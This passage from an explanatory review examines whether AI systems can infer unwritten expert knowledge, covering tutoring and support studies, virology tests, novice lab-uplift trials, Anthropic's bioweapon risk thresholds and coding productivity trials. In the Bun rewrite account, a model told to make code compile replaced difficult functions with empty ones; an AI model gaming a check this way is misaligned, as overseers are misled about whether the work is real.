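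Most of the gain came from speed. The share of problems agents solved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, from 82 per cent. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, similarly found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but did not help them resolve problems more often. The AI also disrupted the work of the best agents. A model may learn a good manner from chats more easily than it learns to diagnose problems, because customers' messages show how they react to an agent's tone but may leave out what was wrong with their software.

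### Drawing rules out of tutors' replies

A support agent who copies a suggestion may never learn the rule behind it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a model could put such rules into words. They used records of online mathematics lessons for children in the first five grades. In one, a child says that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, has ten left. The original tutor, a novice, praises the attempt and awards a point. An expert, later asked what she would have said, suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate.

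Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, 320 of these conversations with both the novice's and the expert's replies, and asked it to work out how expert teachers think. It produced an eight-step guide that told tutors to identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept and ask probing questions, among other steps. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that Wang and colleagues had drawn up from interviews with four expert tutors. They also asked GPT-4o to write two more guides, one without seeing any conversations and one based on the conversations but required to have three steps.

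They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics and randomly assigned them to receive one of the four guides or none. Each group started with 100 people, and 456 remained after exclusions. Each novice replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and Cho and colleagues subtracted each score from the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake:

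| Guidance | Novices | Average gap behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

The guide based on conversations scored about half a point higher than the interview guide and 0.93 points higher than no guidance. It also scored 0.57 points higher than the guide GPT-4o wrote from its general training alone. That last comparison is the most useful for the question of inference, since the conversations seem to have added something the model would not have offered without them.

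The study gives much weaker support to the claim in its title. The conversation guide's advantage over the interview guide came from a 0.82-point difference in caring, while the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. About 60 per cent of replies from novices with the conversation guide began with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent from novices with a guide GPT-4o wrote without conversations. Experts know that encouragement helps, and "Encourage the student" was among the interview guide's options. But that guide listed about ten strategies without indicating which to choose, whereas the conversation guide specified what to do. Its clearer format may explain much of the difference.

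The scoring is another weakness. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's for caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well for usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether children learned more. The comparison with unguided novices may also favour the guides, because the people left in the guided groups were perhaps more attentive. Cho and colleagues excluded people who could not identify the steps in their guide, so the guided groups lost between 6 and 15 people each, while the unguided group lost only one.

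In a separate test, GPT-4o used the guides to write its own replies. Cho and colleagues also gave it advice from a college's website on correcting students, and its replies were about as good overall as with the conversation guide. This suggests that much of what GPT-4o had extracted was already written down. However, replies based on the conversation guide scored 0.4 points higher for usefulness, which is better evidence that the conversations contained something specific to teaching mathematics. Guides based on only one to three conversations gave worse and less consistent results, as we would expect if the model was finding patterns across many cases. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, could not extract a useful guide.

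An AI system can also ask people, as the knowledge engineers did. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that asks employees what the columns of a company's data table mean, and follows up when someone names a colleague who may know more. They tested it in simulated companies, with language models as the employees. It recovered the full description in 94.9 per cent of 864 trials, sometimes without reaching the one specialist who knew everything. The trials can't show whether real people would answer as helpfully, and they tested only facts that somebody could state.

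### What people leave out

Text and records are both flawed because people mostly write down what they think is worth mentioning. A hiker's account of a walk will probably mention the dog that bit her but not that the ground held her weight. Because of this tendency, which AI researchers call reporting bias, how often something appears in text can be a poor guide to how often it occurs in the world. For example, English speakers write "black sheep" far more often than "white sheep", partly because of the idiom and partly because most sheep are white.

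A model can overcome some reporting bias, the tendency to leave obvious facts unwritten, by combining sources. Children's books describe white sheep, and an article on dyeing wool may explain why white fleece is useful. People also state obvious facts when they teach, translate or correct someone. Reporting bias is harder to overcome in specialised work, where there may be no beginner's text that states the basics. If every technician in a laboratory warms a sample by hand before using it, none of them has a reason to record the step.

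Text may be especially poor at conveying what things feel like and how people handle them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 words, such as "flower" and "justice", that thousands of people had already rated on 18 features. Seven of the features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, did not refer directly to the senses or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or torso. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate the words too.

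People disagree with each other about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. Outside the senses and movement, the models showed no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons (four models on seven features), but this fell to 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of those sensory and movement results. When they compared how each model organised the words as a whole, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did only slightly worse on the senses than on the other features but much worse on movement. Google's models did much worse on both.

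OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, as Google did with Gemini, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. To see whether images helped, Xu and colleagues correlated people's ratings on each feature with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.02 for movements of the torso. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that correlated strongly with vision, and the strength of the correlation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. It accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

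The newer models differed from the older ones in other ways, so images may not have caused all of this improvement. But it is not obvious why a general increase in ability would have helped most with visual features. GPT-4 also improved on touch, which suggests that a model can learn something about how an object feels from what it looks like.

These models are several generations old, and newer ones may agree with people more closely. The test also measures skill only indirectly. A model could rate "violin" exactly as people do and still be unable to control a bow, and a robot could play well without matching those ratings. The results are more informative about which parts of human experience text describes well. Writers often say how flowers make them feel, but they rarely describe how their fingers move when they pick one.

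### Can a model itself have tacit knowledge?

A model whose answers fit an unstated rule may or may not know the rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies wanted to explain how someone can know a rule, such as a rule of grammar, without being able to state it. Behaving as the rule requires isn't enough, because a person could have memorised every case separately. Roughly, Davies thought that a single internal state must cause all the behaviour the rule covers.

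Suppose two models make identical predictions for the clinic. One in effect stores a separate answer for every combination of age, temperature and pulse. The other has a single component that becomes active whenever a patient is over 70 with a fast pulse and raises the probability of "Doctor now" in every such case. Only the second model has tacit knowledge of the nurses' rule in Davies's sense.

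Budding uses three requirements for tacit knowledge. We must be able to describe the system's inputs and outputs by their meaning, such as "an old patient with a fast pulse" (semantic description). The inputs that fall under the rule must share an internal feature that the system responds to (syntactic structure). A common mechanism must lead from that feature to the output (causal systematicity). Davies himself denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that the architecture of language models allows them to meet all three requirements.

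Researchers can therefore look for tacit knowledge in a model. If they switched off the shared component, the model's predictions for all the older patients with a fast pulse should change together. A model with such a component is also more likely to handle a combination of readings that never appeared in its records. But it could equally have tacit knowledge of the night nurses' habit of sending everyone in. Davies's definition covers only how a system holds a rule, not whether the rule is good or whether the records contained what the system needed to learn it.

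### Which knowledge leaves a trace?

A model is most likely to infer unstated knowledge when records show many different choices, along with the situation and outcome of each. Much relational tacit knowledge can leave such records. For example, a warehouseman could never list where everything is, but a year of his logged trips to the shelves would show most of it. Text also contains much collective tacit knowledge, because people complain, apologise and joke when someone breaks a social rule. Nobody can write a complete rule for how close is "too close" on a pavement, but novels and advice columns contain thousands of judgements about it. They are less likely to cover the customs of one particular office.

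A habit that everyone shares is harder to find. If the Moscow physicists hung every sapphire on silk, their notebooks would not show that the thread mattered. A model that also had the Glasgow notebooks could compare silk with steel wire, but the two laboratories differed in many other ways, so it could do little more than suggest an experiment. If none of the laser builders recorded the length of their leads, analysis could not find a pattern in the lengths.

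Records of somatic tacit knowledge usually include its results but not the movements that produced them. The Glasgow notebook recorded whose grease was on the thread, so a model could learn from it whose skin worked best, but not how hard to press the thread against the skin. For local knowledge, past records are a better guide to habits than to today's facts. They might show that one supplier's pallets often end up in the wrong bay, but not where this morning's pallet is.

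When experts use AI, their records can also come to contain less of their own knowledge. At the software company, the best agents followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, even though its advice slightly reduced the quality of their chats. The developer keeps training the tool on those agents' chats, so later versions may learn partly from earlier versions' suggestions and have fewer new expert solutions to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the tool was getting worse, but they had few observations of agents who had used it for more than five months.

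## Do AI systems give novices laboratory skill?

A model's inferences from records are useful in a laboratory only if someone there can act on them. Governments and AI developers have tested this mostly in biology, because they worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Models do very well on written tests of practical virology, but when beginners have used them for real laboratory work, the benefit has been smaller and much harder to detect.

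### Written tests of bench craft

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the American non-profit SecureBio introduced in 2025. It focuses on laboratory methods and on working out why an experiment went wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the 279 questions, 172 of which include images, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the total as 322, so there may be more than one version.

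About three dozen leading virologists each answered part of the test and scored 22 per cent on average, according to Hindustan Times. The score looks so low partly because a question can have several correct options. If an answer counts only when every option is judged correctly, a virologist who judges each of five options correctly 74 per cent of the time will get about 22 per cent of the questions right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22).

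Models soon did better. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their own specialties, Luca Righetti writes in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. In May 2026 the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists. In June Anthropic reported a score of 56 per cent for its Claude Mythos 5.

These scores suggest that models have learned a good deal of relational tacit knowledge, the kind of advice an experienced colleague would give but a paper leaves out. They are much weaker evidence about somatic skill, because somebody had to put every question and answer into words or a picture.

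The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got similar results with its own questions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models score almost 90 per cent higher than PhD-level experts on open-ended troubleshooting. Since mid-2025, models have also beaten experts on problems that include a photograph, such as one of a contaminated dish.

Other tests show where models are weaker. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reports that they are fairly good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but worse when a task depends on an expert's sense of which approach is most likely to work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asked models to plan complete experiments that join pieces of DNA. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 27 per cent of the protocol-writing tasks, and 14 of the 50 remained unsolved after ten attempts. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned,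 and only someone who already knew what the experiment needed could see the mistakes. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw data, because the charts and images chosen for papers may hide the ambiguity that scientists deal with every day.

Novices do better on written tasks with a model's help, though they may not get everything the model could give them. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took written tests over two months. According to Hindustan Times, novices with models scored 28 per cent on the VCT, above the experts' average but only about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap may be because the latest models are newer than the ones the novices used. AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds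 of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 54 per cent of those with a model did.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such gains carry over to laboratory work. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

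From late June to late August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had received four hours of training in using language models.

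The study's five tasks together represented the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), join pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. Hong and colleagues told them what each task should achieve but gave no instructions, and the list of available materials included some that no task required. Participants worked alone and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

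The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks. In the table, P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference:

| Outcome | With models | Internet alone | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

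The best evidence that models helped comes from cell culture, where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The figures for regular attenders are less reliable because participants chose whether to keep coming, so comparing only those who did loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

More than half of the novices in the internet group succeeded at cell culture with practice. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be difficult, since people traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye. A beginner with equipment, time and clear feedback can evidently learn some skills that depend on hands and eyes.

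Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that novices with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in cloning, a larger share of the language-model group than of the other group completed it. These 21 results are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent, because the same people went through them in order, and a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead. Still, the pattern fits the idea that models help beginners find out what to do first.

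Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

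### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people finished the core tasks, four in the group with models and five in the other group. Two more completions would have put the group with models ahead. The ratio of its completion rate to the other group's has a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have had any effect from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

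Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish, many more than did. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast 12 and 27 per cent. If the models had doubled the odds of success from the internet group's 6.6 per cent rate, about 12 per cent of the model group would have finished, or nine or ten people out of 77. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting such an improvement, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

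The main result therefore can't show that the models had no effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports some confidence that any effect was not large. That seems right for these models and this amount of time, although participants who had reached the later steps might have finished with a few more weeks.

### Clumsy hands, wrong answers or poor questions?

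Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that the novices struggled only partly because they lacked the manual skill to use the knowledge the models supplied. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reread the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where the cloning task went wrong.

Before doing any cloning at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set by comparing sequences on a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as requesting the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at each person's last attempt and found that 33 had used the right pieces and 29 of those had also used a suitable method; 12 people succeeded at the cloning.

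On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21 per cent), so bench skill looked like the main obstacle. The new count includes only the 29 people who requested materials and had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded (41 per cent). Another 31 people requested materials, but their plans could not have worked however skilled they were. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that these people might have failed at the bench even with a workable plan. Of the 29 people with workable plans, 17 failed, so practical skill remained a serious problem.

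Many of the bad plans came from the models, which often gave incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Joe Torres, an author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An experienced biologist might have noticed these errors, but a novice can waste a week on a wrong answer and then blame her own technique when the experiment fails.

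The way people used the models may have mattered too. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph could have shown a problem they did not know how to describe. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not detectably more successful at cell culture. Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do, so some failures came from both a vague question and a model that answered it badly.

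This matters for forecasts because better models can correct wrong sequences without improving anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, so future trials could find a larger benefit. However, GPT-6 Astra's low pass rate in *BenchBench-Cloning* suggests the problem may remain.

Other SecureBio scientists object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to recognise common failures and years to learn to diagnose undocumented ones. They argue that causing harm may not require this last, expert skill. The cell culture result supports their view of basic skills. The trial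 gives less support to the idea that basic skills are enough, because only about 6 per cent of participants completed the whole core sequence, even with the equipment and materials supplied.

### Other hands-on studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a human protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people with o1 succeeded, and one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without.

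With so few people, chance alone would produce a first-attempt result at least as favourable to o1 about 26 per cent of the time. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and rely more on their observations of people working. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. It was describing a common feature of laboratory equipment rather than the machines on the bench. The problem seemed to disappear after the switch to o1, though some users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

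AISI has also run internal laboratory studies, in which novices were able to succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. This differs from what Hong and colleagues found, but the extra interaction may not have caused the success. People who were more determined, or whose experiments were going well, may have asked more questions. AISI had not published the details when it reported these results, so readers cannot judge how large the benefit was.

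As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial of novices using 2026 models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. Righetti, one of its senior authors, argues in his METR post that researchers should run such trials about every six months to check what written tests seem to show. He also warns that a trial may underestimate what a model can do for people who have had longer to learn to use it.

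In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters say they would double their estimate of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak if a repeat of the trial instead found a fivefold benefit.

### Teams that already have the skill

Developers also worry about people who already have laboratory skills. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, or safety assessment, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, with extra restrictions on Fable 5 for general release. The company judged that Mythos 5 could probably help well-resourced expert teams develop a new biological weapon faster and materially increase their chances of success.

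Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos 5 reaches CB-1, but applies the corresponding protections as if it does. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, though less clearly than earlier models did. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

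The evidence for the June judgement came from written work and computer tests. Experts questioned the model and rated its help. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models, drew up attack scenarios. They reported moderate to high benefits at most stages, with the weakest in acquiring and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps.

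Anthropic got its strongest evidence from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

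If the two kinds of team were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is compatible with Anthropic's suggestion that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team worked with the model, so the exercise cannot show how big that advantage would have been without it.

Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. Its reviewers found that the model underestimated how failures at the bench accumulate over many steps, and that its protocols remained superficial until an expert refined them. An expert team has practical experience that might correct these weaknesses. It can already grow cells, and it has a better chance of noticing a wrong sequence before ordering materials. Anthropic's judgement is therefore compatible with the disappointing results for novices, who needed the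 models to make up for skills that an expert team already has.

Anthropic considered the risk serious enough to block almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. It cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which access to such models could accelerate.

No one has yet published a laboratory trial showing how much a model helps experienced biologists. Righetti expects trials of expert teams to be much harder to run than the one with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure, and research that could help someone make a weapon needs closer oversight.

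## How much does missing local context cost AI systems at work?

Trials with expert programmers are easier to run than trials with expert biologists. Programmers already have a list of tasks, their computers can record how they work, and a colleague usually checks the result. Most of a software project is also text, so a model can read nearly everything the programmers have produced, and mainly lacks what they know about the project but have never written down.

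### The same jobs, timed twice

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. They measure length by how long skilled people take. Most of their tasks require little knowledge of any particular project, so they also tried some real jobs from one of their own code repositories. They timed the maintainers, who look after that code, and outside contractors, who were experienced programmers but new to it. Four of the jobs have times for both groups:

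| Job | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that could not find a file | 5 | 81 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Change the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of a request that covered two jobs | 5 | 69 | 1 | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

A score of 1 means a maintainer would accept the work as it is, and 0.25 means it needs minor changes first. The contractors spent almost six hours on work that took the maintainers 35 minutes.

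Local knowledge accounts for only part of the difference. Some contractors had to look up DVC, a publicly documented tool for managing data, or refresh their memory of a standard statistical method. The models had this general knowledge but struggled to work within a real project. Like the contractors, they lacked what the maintainers had learned on the job.

The contractors' times were a much better guide to how the models would do than the maintainers' times. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, so adding the comments, which took a maintainer five minutes, should have been easy for it. Yet o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all failed, in about 30 attempts between them. Their failure is less surprising given that the same job took a contractor an hour and a half. If contractors typically take ten times as long as maintainers, a model with a four-hour horizon would have an even chance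 of completing a job that takes a maintainer 24 minutes. But four jobs can't establish a typical ratio, and the models date from 2024.

### A slowdown that has probably ended

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps people who already have the local knowledge. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks for which AI was allowed. Between February and June 2025, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

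The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent. Experts in economics predicted a 39 per cent reduction, and experts in machine learning predicted 38 per cent. Instead, jobs took 19 per cent longer with AI, which would add about 23 minutes to a two-hour job. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20 per cent.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and thought five probably contributed. One was that the AI lacked the programmers' unwritten knowledge of their repositories. A participant explained that the model had no information about what data the code would handle, so it could not identify a line that had to stay for "this weird case of backwards compatibility". Another compared the AI to a new contributor who makes changes in the wrong place. These are impressions from interviews, but AI also seemed to slow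 people down more on the kinds of task they had done before.

Missing local knowledge can explain why the AI was not much help, but it can't by itself explain why people became slower. They were free to ignore the AI, and would have lost only a few minutes if they had stopped using it once they found it useless. They probably kept using it partly because they thought it was saving them time. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The AI sometimes had better local knowledge than the participants, and it showed one programmer a useful function in the project's own code that the programmer "didn't even know existed".

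The 19 per cent figure is now out of date. METR (2026) reports a second experiment, which started in August 2025 and used newer tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, jobs took the returning programmers an estimated 18 per cent less time (95 per cent interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new programmers an estimated 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a time saving of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on jobs that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

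METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the people who benefit most from AI avoided the experiment. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did join told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It regards the results as very weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

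AI appeared to help the returning programmers more than the new group, although the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. If local knowledge were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite, because many in the new group worked on smaller and younger projects with less unwritten history. The returning programmers presumably knew their projects at least as well as before, so better tools seem to have overcome much of their earlier disadvantage without anyone writing that knowledge down.

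More recently, Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, AI coding tools must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. That is a large assumption, since AI may write longer code, and others at METR disagree with him. But if he is even roughly right, a company can gain a great deal from AI in a codebase full of local conventions, at least when people who know those conventions supervise it.

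### When the code contains nearly everything

A model needs much less unwritten knowledge if someone has already built the product and written good tests for it. Bun, a popular program that runs JavaScript, was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Their mistakes kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, can detect many such mistakes before the program runs. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, thought a small team would need a full year to translate the code into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes doing it in 11 days in May with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

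Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies used as their list of jobs. They then ran Bun's tests, which make about a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in. Within two days of the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The remaining 23 passed on every platform by 14 May.

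Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the model looking good. But part of his account can be checked. He writes that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing evidence that it contained the new version.

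Bun suited this method unusually well. Sumner wanted the new version to behave exactly like the old one, so no one had to decide what Bun should do or remember the reasons for its existing behaviour. A model that translates a strange line kept for backwards compatibility will preserve its effect without knowing why the line is there. The tests also recorded much of what the team had learned about correct behaviour, in a form a machine could check.

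Even so, Sumner had to supply some knowledge himself. Before the translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Bun's coding patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. He also corrected the instructions when the process went wrong. At one point, copies of the model undid each other's work in the shared repository. At another, the model was told to make everything compile and replaced difficult functions with empty ones. The model did the rest of the work. A few hours of an expert's attention may be enough when files already contain most of the knowledge, as they did here after five years of work.

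To add a feature or redesign a program, a model needs to know what people want and why they made earlier choices. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that the reasons for a program's structure matter more than the structure itself when judging whether the program is fit for its purpose. She reports that several papers at a 2026 conference used AI to work out the design of software from its code. These attempts largely succeeded in finding the parts and their dependencies, but mostly failed to recover the programmers' ideas behind the arrangement.

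One of her examples concerns software that measures wafers in a semiconductor factory. An engineer changed some data that his component collected for its own use, and people elsewhere complained because they had come to rely on it without telling him. Fixing a bug could also cause trouble if another team had adjusted its software to compensate. A model that read only the engineer's component could not have discovered these dependencies. A model with access to every other team's code might have done better than he did.

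### Giving a model the missing knowledge

The simplest remedy is to put a firm's documents in the model's context or let it search them. Shaw mentions a tool called Unblocked that tries to reconstruct a software project's background from notes and conversations, but it needs access to all the internal discussions. Documents can help with what she calls implicit context, which someone could infer from other information, but not with tacit context, which nobody has recorded and people may not be aware of. Even live data may leave gaps. Shaw once visited a chemical plant whose new central control room showed readings from the whole site. The operators had less control than they expected, because they used to notice problems from faint smells and changes in sound while walking around.

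A model also has to consult the documents and learn from what it reads. Kwa and colleagues gave models a task with an unfamiliar programming interface and told them where to find its instructions. The models usually guessed how the interface worked and opened the instructions only after getting an error. *CL-bench* (2026), from researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether models can learn from material they are unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country. In the scores published with the test, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the 1,899 tasks, and ten models averaged 17.2 per cent.

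Those scores probably understate how well the models learned. A task has about 17 separate requirements on average, and a model has to meet all of them to pass. If it met each one 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about a quarter of the tasks (0.92¹⁷ ≈ 0.24). A single missed requirement can still matter, though, because a model that follows 16 of a firm's 17 rules for handling an invoice may send it to the wrong department. The scores come from models released in 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

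With persistent memory, a model can save notes from one session and read them in the next. Once a programmer has explained why the strange line must stay, nobody should have to explain it again. But the model has to recognise that the reason is worth saving, and someone has to delete the note when the old version goes out of use. The right note may also be hard for the model to find among thousands.

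Fine-tuning on a firm's data is better suited to habits that appear in many records, like the questions that good support agents ask, than to a fact that somebody mentioned once. The firm also has to repeat the training as its practices change, much as DEC had to keep revising XCON's rules. Becker and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on a particular repository might have made it more useful in their trial, but they did not try it.

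A more ambitious approach is to keep training the model as it works, so that it learns from its mistakes as an employee does. But new training can damage a model's existing skills, and dishonest customers may mislead a model that learns from them. This approach also requires a way to identify which of the model's decisions were mistakes. A test can show within minutes that a program is broken, but programmers may take a year to discover that its design is hard to change.

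People need time to learn a workplace too. Kwa and colleagues treat a one-month time horizon as an important threshold partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month. A system that can manage a month-long task might pick up local knowledge the same way. It could read the files much faster than a person, but it would still have to wait until the end of the month to see how the accounts department closes its books.

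### Claude keeps a shop

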